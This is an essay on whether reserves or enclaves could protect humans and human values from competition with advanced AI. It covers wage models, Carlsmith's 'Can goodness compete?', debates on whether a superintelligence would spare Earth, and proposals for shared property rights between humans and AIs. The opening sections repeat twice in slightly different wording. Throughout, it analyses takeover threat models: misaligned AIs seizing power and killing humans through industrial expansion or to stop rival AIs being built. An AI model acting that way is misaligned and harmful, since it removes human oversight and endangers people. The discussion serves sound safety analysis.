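# Protected reserves and enclaves for people and values that cannot compete

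## Why some people and values would need protection, and when a protection lasts

A reserve is a place, activity or period that a rule closes to some competitors or uses, so that whatever is inside doesn't have to compete with them. For example, national parks keep out loggers and miners, and rest-day laws stop shops from taking one another's customers on a Sunday. A reserve is also an enclave if a community lives inside it and governs at least some of its own affairs, as on an American Indian reservation. Every reserve depends on a protector with the power to uphold or break the rule, usually a state but sometimes a group of states.

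If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, then people may survive only where a rule protects them from competition. The same may be true of the slower and costlier ways of living that some people prefer. Proposed protections include leaving Earth to humans while AI industry expands elsewhere, relying on a property law that humans and AIs share, and reserving some jobs for people. Under some of these proposals, the protector would be an AI system.

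### What it means to be unable to compete

A being or a value cannot compete when keeping it takes resources that a rival can use for growth instead. Because growth compounds, the rival can keep pulling ahead without being hostile.

Horses are the usual example. In 1910, American farming, transport and war still relied on them. By 1960, engines had replaced them in all three and the country's horse population had fallen by 85%, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. A horse in 1960 could pull about as much as a horse in 1910, but a tractor could haul more for the money it took to feed and stable the horse. The economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers might be replaced in the same way, and in 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, the warning looked sound. Unemployment then mostly stayed well below that level, and most economists now scoff at the comparison.

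The comparison failed because machines always left something essential for people to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, would remove that reason. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would then happen to wages. It assumes that each kind of work could be done with some finite amount of compute (computing power), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A worker's wage can then never rise above the price of the compute needed to do the same job, because at a higher wage employers would buy the compute instead.

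Comparative advantage, the principle that even a party worse at everything gains by specialising and trading, does not preserve labour's share of income here. If humans kept one essential kind of work to themselves, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would gain by using compute for that work too. Labour's share of income goes to zero. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10^18 operations a second at the upper estimate, and long-run compute could reach 10^54, so the whole human population would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

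Wages in Restrepo's model nevertheless stay positive and on average exceed their level before AGI. People may also keep some jobs permanently because, as Fortune (2026) summarised the argument, those jobs are not important enough to bother replacing.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is much gloomier because he treats land as a fixed input. His production function is Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital and W is land, with a + b + c = 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor k, the wage is multiplied by k^(−c), so it falls unless technology improves enough to compensate. Barnett expects technology to do so for a while, possibly many years, and then to run into physical limits. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers die, labour becomes scarce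 and pay recovers. Once AIs can replace the workers, this floor drops to the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

For anyone planning an enclave, Barnett's assumption matters more than Restrepo's. Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes the total grows forever, so nothing people need ever runs short. But an enclave needs land, and land that grows food could also hold computers. Barnett rightly adds that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if their wages could not feed them, but each of those incomes lasts only as long as someone more powerful honours it. The remaining horses similarly depend on how their owners feel about them. People keep them largely for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, and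 in far smaller numbers than before the car.

### Carlsmith's question

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the general problem in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, "Can goodness compete?". (Carlsmith works at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, according to the page for a later interview, Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*.) He starts from the premise that power wins competitions, and that power is different from goodness. A firm under enough pressure gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive, and would give none if it could hire workers who didn't need it. Carlsmith worries that unlimited competition would cut back leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness in the same way.

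Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, since most people work to look after themselves, but AI could separate these roles.

On labour Carlsmith is blunt: in the long run biological humans lose at almost every job. The common reply is that everyone will still want human priests and poets, and Carlsmith's answer is that this assumes people still have the money to pay for them. Keeping human labour central to the economy would take enormous restrictions on competition, and Carlsmith doubts that this is the right path anyway. (In the Forethought interview he sounded slightly less sure. A conversation with an economist had complicated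 his view of whether people might still have jobs, though he still expected labour's share of income to fall.)

Human labour could become uncompetitive without human values losing out too. AI systems could do the work, outcompete rivals and give people the proceeds to spend as they like. The optimistic case rests on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that an agent with good values can gather resources by copying whatever its rivals do, and differ from them only in how it ultimately uses those resources. If this assumption holds, human values don't need protection from competition.

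Carlsmith thinks it may well fail. His main example is a civilisation with "locust-like" values, which pursues growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose this civilisation and another are spreading through space, and either could travel to the next galaxy 1% faster by burning all the resources of the current one. The locusts would do it, but a civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy would refuse. An arms race is easier to fix, at least in principle, because both sides would prefer to stop and can agree to, whereas locusts would gain nothing from agreeing to slow down.

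Carlsmith also lists less exotic handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may stop to reflect while others press on. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, whom a rival without that commitment can ignore. This vulnerability is the most relevant to enclaves. People need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. Maintaining these conditions takes resources, and an opponent can threaten them.

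There are decent objections to this argument. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair because it lets him pick the rival. One can always imagine a value system with an edge over yours, but it may not be among the actual competitors. One reader who replied to the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, in which case whoever reaches a place first could hold it with few resources. On that view, letting locusts run free would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. I would not expect this to help an enclave much, though, because distance protects star systems from each other, while a community on Earth lives next to its protector or inside its territory.

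## Why some people and values would need protection, and when a protection lasts

A reserve is a place, activity or period from which a rule excludes some competitors or uses, so that whatever is inside does not have to compete with them. For example, national parks keep out loggers and miners, and rest-day laws stop shops from taking one another's customers on Sundays. A reserve is also an enclave if a community lives inside it and governs at least some of its own affairs, as on an American Indian reservation. Every reserve depends on a protector, meaning whoever has the power to uphold or break the rule, which is usually a state and sometimes a group of states.

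If AI systems come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, humans and the slower, costlier ways of living some of them prefer may survive only where a rule keeps the competition out. Proposals for protecting them include leaving Earth to humans while AI industry expands elsewhere, relying on property law that humans and AIs share, and reserving some jobs for people. In some of these proposals, the protector would be an AI system.

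### What it means to be unable to compete

A being or a value cannot compete when maintaining it uses resources that a rival can put into growth. Because growth compounds, even a rival that isn't hostile will pull further ahead over time.

Horses are the usual example. In 1910, American farming, transport and war still relied on them. By 1960, engines had taken over all three and the horse population had fallen by 85%, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. A horse in 1960 could pull about as much as a horse in 1910, but the money spent feeding and stabling it could buy more haulage from a tractor. The economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers might be replaced in the same way, and in 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, the warning looked sound. Unemployment then mostly stayed well below that level, and most economists now scoff at the comparison.

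Past machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do all the work people do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in that case. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute (computing power) could do each kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The wage for a job therefore can't settle above the price of the compute needed to do it, because employers would buy the compute instead.

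Comparative advantage, the principle that even a party worse at everything gains by specialising and trading, does not preserve labour's share of income here. If humans kept one essential kind of work to themselves, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would gain by using compute for that work too. Labour's share therefore goes to zero. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10^18 operations a second at the upper estimate, and long-run compute could reach 10^54 operations a second, so the whole human population would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

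In Restrepo's model, wages still stay positive and on average exceed their level before AGI. People may also keep some jobs permanently because, as Fortune (2026) summarised the argument, those jobs aren't important enough to bother automating.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is much more pessimistic, and the disagreement is about land. Barnett models output as Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital, W is land, which is fixed, and a + b + c = 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor k, the wage changes by a factor k^(−c), so it falls unless technology makes up the difference. Barnett thinks technology may well do so for many years, and then run into physical limits. In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence recover because workers die and labour becomes scarce. Once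 AIs can replace those workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

For anyone planning an enclave, Barnett's assumption matters more than Restrepo's. Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes the total grows forever, so nothing essential ever runs short. But an enclave needs land, and land that grows food could also hold computers. As Barnett notes, people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if their wages could not feed them, but each of those incomes lasts only as long as someone more powerful honours it. Horses are in a similar position. People now keep them largely for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, and in far smaller numbers than before the car.

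### Carlsmith's question

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the general problem in "Can goodness compete?", a July 2025 talk in San Francisco. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, according to Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, the page for a later interview.) He starts from the idea that power wins competitions and that power is different from goodness. A firm under enough competitive pressure gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive, and it would give none if it could hire workers who didn't need any. Carlsmith worries that unlimited competition would cut leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness in the same way.

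He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, since most people work to look after themselves, but AI could separate the roles.

Carlsmith says that in the long run biological humans will lose at almost every job. He says the common reply, that everyone will still want human priests and poets, assumes people will still have the money to pay for them. Keeping human labour central to the economy would take enormous restrictions on competition, and he doubts that this is the right path anyway. He sounded slightly less sure in the Forethought interview. A conversation with an economist had complicated his view of whether people might still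 have jobs, though he still expected labour's share of income to fall.

Human values would not necessarily lose out if human labour did. AI systems could do the work, outcompete rivals and give the proceeds to people to spend as they like. The optimistic case that human values therefore need no protection rests on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption: an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gather resources, and differ from them only in how it eventually uses those resources.

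Carlsmith thinks protection may well fail. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want growth and consumption for their own sake. If two civilisations were spreading through space, and burning a whole galaxy's resources let them reach the next one 1% faster, locusts would burn it, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse. An arms race is easier to fix, at least in principle, because both sides would prefer to stop and can agree to, whereas locusts have nothing to gain from an agreement to slow down.

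Carlsmith also lists less exotic handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may stop to reflect while others press on. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, whom a rival without that commitment can ignore. This last handicap is the most relevant to enclaves. People need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, which take resources to maintain and which an opponent can threaten.

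Carlsmith concedes that this argument is a little unfair because it lets him pick the rival. Some imaginable value system will always have an edge over yours, but it may not be among your real competitors. One reader who replied to the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, and so guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That estimate is little comfort to an enclave on Earth, which lies beside its protector or inside its territory and so lacks the distance that may protect one star system from another.

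An audience member objected that markets are also a form of competition, and that they reward whoever gives people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so they serve people well as long as people have money. The fact that competition produced us is also a weak argument for letting it continue. In the interview, he compared humanity to a middle-sized fish that is about to create bigger fish. The middle-sized fish can be glad that competition got this far and still want it to stop.

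If nobody can outgrow or bargain with some competitors, the remaining options are to stop them from arising or to keep them small. That might mean limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology or military build-up. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of this, and he finds it alarming. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power that can hold down every dangerous rival can also turn totalitarian, or stagnate as guilds and monopolies do when nobody can challenge them. Suppressing rivals might also fail, since selection happens at many levels at once and no ruler can watch them all.

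An enclave is a more modest plan because it restrains competition only at its own border. Carlsmith's interviewer imagined a society of gardeners who face an industrial swarm and compete just long enough to securely mark out some territory. But that territory might not stay secure, because any power strong enough to keep the swarm out could also let it in.

### What a reserve can shelter, and how the shelter goes

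People, activities and values need different kinds of protection. People need land, food and safety, which a reserve can provide even if its residents produce nothing that outsiders want to buy. An activity, such as a craft or a weekly day of rest, needs a rule that keeps competitors out of a market or out of certain hours, and those who practise it can live anywhere. A value needs people who continue to hold it from one generation to the next, which a reserve cannot guarantee. A reserve can therefore keep its residents alive and well while the way of life it was meant to protect disappears.

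Erosion, meaning any loss of protection, comes by three routes:

- **The law changes.** The protector repeals the rule, loosens it or shrinks the area it covers.
- **The law stands but nobody enforces it.** The result is a paper protection: the map still shows a reserve while loggers or settlers work inside it.
- **The insiders leave or sell.** The border holds, and the community drains away through it by choice, or under the kind of pressure that makes choice a generous word.

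Different threats need different defences. Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, doesn't keep out trespassers, and guards can't stop a parliament from repealing the protection. Inalienable title, ownership that the holders cannot sell, prevents sales but doesn't stop the young from moving out. Leaving could be an especially serious problem next to an AI economy, if it offered much better medicine and far more wealth than were available inside.

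### When a protection lasts

A simple condition ties these pieces together. Let V be the value the protector places on the reserve, and P the penalty it expects for breaking the protection. Let O be the opportunity cost: what the protector, or those who press on it, give up by leaving the reserve alone. Measure all three in the same units. The protection lasts while

V + P > O.

Now suppose O grows at a steady rate g while V and P stay where they are. The protection fails after T years, when O has caught up:

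T = ln((V + P)/O) / g.

This model is only illustrative. It is not fitted to real reserves here, and the example's starting ratio is arbitrary.

Say that V + P begins at 100 times O, which looks like a very safe margin. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. At 3% growth the protection fails after about 153 years, and at 30% after about 15. (These figures use continuous growth. Compounding once a year gives 156 and 18.)

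The 3% is roughly today's growth rate: the International Monetary Fund forecasts global growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The 30% is much more contentious. Some academic models of fully autonomous AI produce growth of 30% a year or more, as InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* notes, but most economists don't expect it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Even in a scenario where AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030, their median forecast for American growth was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%.

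| Yearly growth of O | Years until failure if V + P starts at 100 × O | Years if it starts at 1,000 × O |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about world growth now) | 153 | 230 |
| 3.5% (economists' median, rapid AI progress) | 132 | 197 |
| 7% (top of the economists' range) | 66 | 99 |
| 30% (some models of fully autonomous AI) | 15 | 23 |

The right-hand column shows that a larger fixed margin only delays the end of a protection when growth is exponential. Making the penalty and the protector's goodwill ten times larger adds 77 years at 3% growth and fewer than eight at 30%.

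The model underestimates the risk because it assumes that O changes smoothly, but a mineral discovery or a war can suddenly multiply the value of a piece of land. V can also drop suddenly if a new government takes power, or if developers replace an AI system with one that cares less. Since a mined mountain can rarely be restored or a sold farm recovered, the condition has to hold in the worst year as well as on average.

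It also applies to people other than the protector. A poacher places little or no value on the reserve, so only P deters him, and P is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For an insider, V is attachment to the place and O is the life on offer outside. A protector can keep its own promise and still lose the reserve because other people have more to gain than to lose by poaching or leaving.

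V may also grow, which makes the protection last longer. A richer protector may value the reserve more, just as people who have enough to eat are more able to care about wilderness. If V grows at a rate h, and P is small enough to ignore, the time to failure becomes ln(V/O)/(g − h). With O growing at 30% and V at 25%, the protection lasts 92 years instead of 15. If V keeps pace with O, it never fails. The outcome depends on the gap between the two rates, so very fast growth does not by itself end the protection.

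The condition compares O with V + P and does not include the protector's total wealth. Growing wealth therefore helps only if it raises V, or slows the growth of O by providing easier places to expand. The reserve could easily become a shrinking share of the protector's wealth if most growth took place off the planet, since Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Keeping the reserve might then seem a small sacrifice, and a protector that cared even slightly might not bother to reopen the question. But a protector with no regard for the reserve and no penalty to fear would still gain by taking it, however rich it already was.

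## Leaving Earth to humans: the argument from a small share of sunlight

The largest reserve anyone has proposed is Earth. AIs would build their industry around the Sun and on other planets and asteroids, and leave Earth to people. The idea is attractive because nearly all sunlight misses Earth and nearly all the matter in the solar system lies elsewhere, so an AI civilisation could apparently spare us and still have almost everything it wanted.

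People could write such a division into law while they still hold power. But most of the debate is about a harder case, in which AIs have already taken power and nobody can punish them for breaking a promise. The penalty (P) is then close to zero, so Earth stays protected only while the value the AIs place on leaving it alone (V) exceeds what they would gain by using it (O). The hopeful claim is that O is so small that almost any V would exceed it.

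### The $77 comparison

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this claim in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything.) He agrees that Earth intercepts a tiny share of the Sun's output, about 4.5 × 10^−10. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77. But people with $170 billion don't give $77 to every stranger who asks, so we shouldn't expect a gift just because someone could easily afford it.

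The arithmetic is right. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,371 km at a distance d of 149.6 million km. By the time sunlight gets that far it has spread over a sphere of radius d, so the share that hits Earth is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying by $170 billion gives $77.

Feeding people would take far less than that. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares calculate how much in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. Earth receives roughly 200,000 times as much from the Sun. On the billionaire's scale, the food energy for everyone alive comes to about 0.04 cents, although the real figure would be higher because crops capture so little sunlight.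 Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would still refuse unless it preferred living humans to every other use of those 800 gigawatts. Most people likewise don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with surplus sugar, though it would cost them almost nothing.

Soares argues more directly in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere. It would burn the biosphere if that released more energy than the burning used. By a figure Soares quotes from memory, a square metre of biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that area, which would be a small gain but still a gain. An AI that ignored the biosphere could also kill it by accident, since Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

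The billionaire comparison therefore shows that wealth alone is not enough to make someone give, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what an AI would do. A billionaire who said yes to everyone would be broke after 2.2 billion requests, and the strangers he turns away do not die for lack of $77. Billionaires also pay for many odd things. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's likely position under superintelligence, recalled that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The reader didn't find this very reassuring, because the public had no say in what it got.

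### Why gains from trade do not protect land

Some people hope that AIs will leave humans alone because trading with humans is profitable. This hope rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo illustrated with England and Portugal. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 and 80, so it is better at both. If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, England works 220 hours and Portugal works 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, both consume the same as before, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

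Both countries gain from trade compared with being left alone, so the result applies only to parties that can choose to be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still have the Portuguese specialise efficiently, but they would receive whatever he decided to give them, because their alternative to working for him would be death, not self-sufficiency. Horses were in the same position, since they never agreed to trade with their owners and could not opt out.

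The principle of comparative advantage also determines only who should do which task, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains. It therefore does not rule out the below-subsistence wages that Barnett warned of.

An AI may also have a reason to seize people's land, because the land could be worth more to it than their labor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family's work is worth $20,000 a year to an AI, and that the AI could make $1 million a year by covering the family's farm with solar panels and computers. The AI would gain from trading with the family, but it would gain fifty times as much from seizing the farm. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Europeans who took Native American land: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

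An AI could find it worthwhile to seize people's resources even if it had only a small chance of success. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day, and an AI so productive that it would try to seize that person's resources even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success. If people already have guarantees against seizure, comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with them, which can benefit both sides. But it doesn't protect people who lack those guarantees, so their security has to come from ownership rights.

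Sceptics often sum all this up by saying that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the usual explanation, that ants have nothing humans couldn't make or take for themselves. Ants can't understand an offer, whereas people can negotiate and keep their word. That makes people better trading partners than ants, but their work may still be worth less than their land.

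### Whether a little care would be enough

If trade won't save Earth, the AI has to want to spare it. Paul Christiano thinks a very weak preference would be enough. In a reply to Soares, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain in resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend vastly more than that on preserving the environment, or on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all. He could imagine arguments that lower the chance of an AI caring slightly to 50%, but not to 10%.

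In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

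Greenblatt attributes perhaps 40% of this hope to AIs caring about people for their own sake. The other 60% comes from bargains with other agents, of which the simplest is a sale. An AI might one day meet aliens who would pay to find humans alive. More speculatively, a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could simulate an AI that wrongly believes it has won, and reward it for sparing the people in the simulation. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure that it wasn't being tested in this way. Some theorists also argue that an agent's choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, which gives it a reason to be considerate to what they care about. (They call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.)

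Soares considers evidential cooperation "mumbojumbo", though he finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, mostly from aliens. This reader reasoned that if humans lose control of AI here, they probably lose it almost everywhere, so the few who keep it will have little to offer on everyone else's behalf. Bargains are also a poor foundation for an enclave, because a buyer might be satisfied with a few thousand humans, or with recordings of their brains, and not care whether they still had a planet.

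I think much of the dispute about slight care comes from two different meanings of "slight". *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach, so a billionth of the total is four galaxies. An AI that values every additional galaxy as much as the last will give up four of them for Earth only if it values Earth more than four galaxies, however many others it has. If the AI instead divides its resources among its concerns in fixed proportions, however rich it becomes, a weight of one billionth on Earth is enough for it to give up the four galaxies. Christiano and Greenblatt have something like the second AI in mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares something much closer to the first.

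Soares defends the first picture with a parable, reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Humans might fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never feel they had enough to spare a galaxy for titanium cubes. An AI may care as little about people as humans do about titanium cubes. But failing to make a titanium cube wrongs nobody, whereas people already live on Earth and want to stay. Greenblatt asks what humans would do if they were in charge and found aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet. He doubts that humans would kill them to turn the planet into computers, and he thinks it reasonably plausible that AIs would show the same respect for existing minds.

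His critics reply that humans are a single example, and that an AI would have this kind of respect only if people had already solved most of the alignment problem (giving AIs the values their makers intend). Soares likewise thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as alignment in general. I find this less convincing than the galaxy argument, because people who train AIs on human writing could partly fail to align them and still give them some regard for humans.

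But the AI would have to care about actual humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, and expects that it would then build an improved version. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the same supplement, gives the example of imaginary artificial horses that are cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more affectionate. If such horses had existed, even people who love horses might have kept far fewer real ones.

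Humans would also be competing with other causes for a share. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for each of a million causes would spend only a tenth of 1%, so having many causes to support need not stop it from giving humans a share. But the more possible causes there are, the harder it is to predict that humans would be among those it chose. Advocates answer that humanity created the AI and appears throughout its training data, so it would be far more prominent to the AI than one stranger among billions is to a billionaire. People fund nature reserves, and they choose which species to save partly by how much they notice them.

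### The expensive period comes first

The argument so far assumes a mature civilisation with a whole star to use. An AI that has just taken power has its factories, power stations and computers on Earth, so Earth is close to 100% of what it has. Keeping the air breathable then means building more slowly or somewhere less convenient. Christiano therefore thinks that pollution from very fast industrial growth is a more plausible cause of human deaths than a Dyson sphere.

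Greenblatt expects the delay to be short. Moving people into shelters before the environment became deadly would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth undamaged, by doing more of the growth in space, would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. For a patient AI, the main loss from such a delay would be galaxies that move permanently out of reach because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Greenblatt puts that loss at less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually reach.

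An impatient AI would lose far more from the same delay. If it discounts the future at 3% a year, as a human investor might, waiting a month reduces the value of everything it expects to get by about 0.25%, which is 2.5 million times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth. The table converts each of these losses into the equivalent share of a $170 billion fortune.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
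|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output | 0.04 cents |
| Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains | about 10^−12 of long-run resources | 17 cents |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Growth lost by leaving Earth undamaged | under 10^−9 of long-run resources | under $170 |
| A month's delay, discounted at 3% a year | 2.5 × 10^−3 of expected value | $425 million |

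Impatience could still help humans, because an impatient AI may prefer a quick deal with them to a long struggle for control.

Competition among AIs could be more dangerous to humanity than impatience. Christiano considers it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If several AIs are fighting or racing, one that gets ahead by a few days may win a much larger share, even though the group gains almost nothing from the faster pace. An AI that stopped to build shelters could lose nearly everything to a rival that didn't. All of them might prefer an agreement to spare Earth, but Earth's survival would depend on whether they could enforce it.

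Early AIs would also have more to fear from people. Soares argues that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them. One reader answered that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. This seems right for an AI that is already secure, but one only slightly stronger than humanity couldn't yet supply those guards and might kill many people just to improve its odds.

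Greenblatt guesses that there is a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over. He attributes about 15 points of this to industrial growth, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead (or altered beyond recognition). Including scenarios in which some people survive, he expects about half of everyone alive to die. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures deserve little weight. On his figures, much of the danger remains even if sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources. Slight care for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI would have to care much more to accept a lower chance of success for their sake.

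### Surviving on a sliver

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes the argument from a small share of sunlight further than Christiano or Greenblatt do. The essay predicts that if AI development continues on its current course, humanity will probably survive, live as well as a small allotment of matter and energy permits, and never regain control of its future. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a by-product of farmers extracting something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no reason to treat people that way. Sharing its best technology with people would also take almost no extra resources, since only matter and computing power would still be scarce.

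The argument depends on AIs having at least a slight regard for humanity, as the essay's author accepts in the discussion. The essay compares them to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The humans probably wouldn't let it die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe. If the AIs could also stop their own values from drifting, their regard for humanity and the protection it provides would last indefinitely.

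An AI could value humans at anything from a trillionth to a thousandth of its resources and still leave them a sliver. I therefore doubt one reader's objection that this outcome needs a very fragile balance, in which AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. The form survival takes does look fragile, because an AI that cares only slightly has reason to choose the arrangement that satisfies it with the fewest resources. Leaving Earth alone uses the most resources of the options on offer. Shelters use fewer, and digital copies fewer still. The essay even suggests that a superintelligence unwilling to give up much might let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve a future for humanity but kill everyone who had hoped to live in the reserve.

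An enclave also has to govern some of its own affairs, and none of the resource estimates covers that. People on a protected Earth might run their towns, schools and courts without troubling the AIs. But they presumably couldn't build a rival AI or expand into territory the AIs wanted, and they might live under permanent surveillance to enforce this. They would have no way to object if the AIs later moved the boundary. A larger allotment would matter too. According to the essay, people confined to a small share could never grow into minds as capable as the AIs in charge, and they would have much less energy to draw on in the very distant future, as usable energy ran out everywhere.

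The essay therefore treats survival on a small share of resources as a large loss, and argues for a long pause in AI development, perhaps a thousand years, before humanity creates a rival for them. If, as Greenblatt estimates, each year of delay loses roughly a billionth of the reachable universe, a thousand years would lose about a millionth, whereas keeping only a small share would mean losing nearly all of it. Most of the harm from waiting would fall on people alive today, who would die before a superintelligence could develop the medicine to save them.

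## Relying on property law shared by humans and AIs

An AI that cared nothing for people might still respect their property if it owned property itself, because robbing them would weaken the law that protects its own holdings. On this view, humans need no special zone, since the same law protects their land, shares and savings. The proposal relies less on V, the value AIs place on leaving people alone, than on P, the penalty for taking what people own.

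Defenders of this approach disagree about whether people must still be useful for property law to protect them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), argue that AIs will keep the peace because they gain from trading with humans, which requires humans to have something to sell. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that people could live entirely off their investments and still be safe. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI labs simulated tasks for training their models.

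### Why robbing humans might frighten other AIs

Assadi would give property rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals, a standard no existing model met in early 2026. AIs that qualified could refuse work or charge for it, make contracts, and own land or shares. People could own anything except these AIs.

The argument starts with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and take their property, and would easily win a war over it. They don't, partly out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the larger reason is that everyone else would fear losing their own property next. People who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so there would soon be little worth buying with the seized wealth.

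Russia between 1918 and 1921 provides some evidence of what mass confiscation does to an economy. The Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

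Assadi expects AIs to reason as the 49 states do. If the strongest AIs killed humans for being useless, weaker AIs would notice that newer models will one day make them useless too. They might refuse to work for the same wages, or wreck their own data centres before anyone could seize them. Even an AI that felt safe would therefore be worse off for robbing humans, because it employs and trades with weaker AIs.

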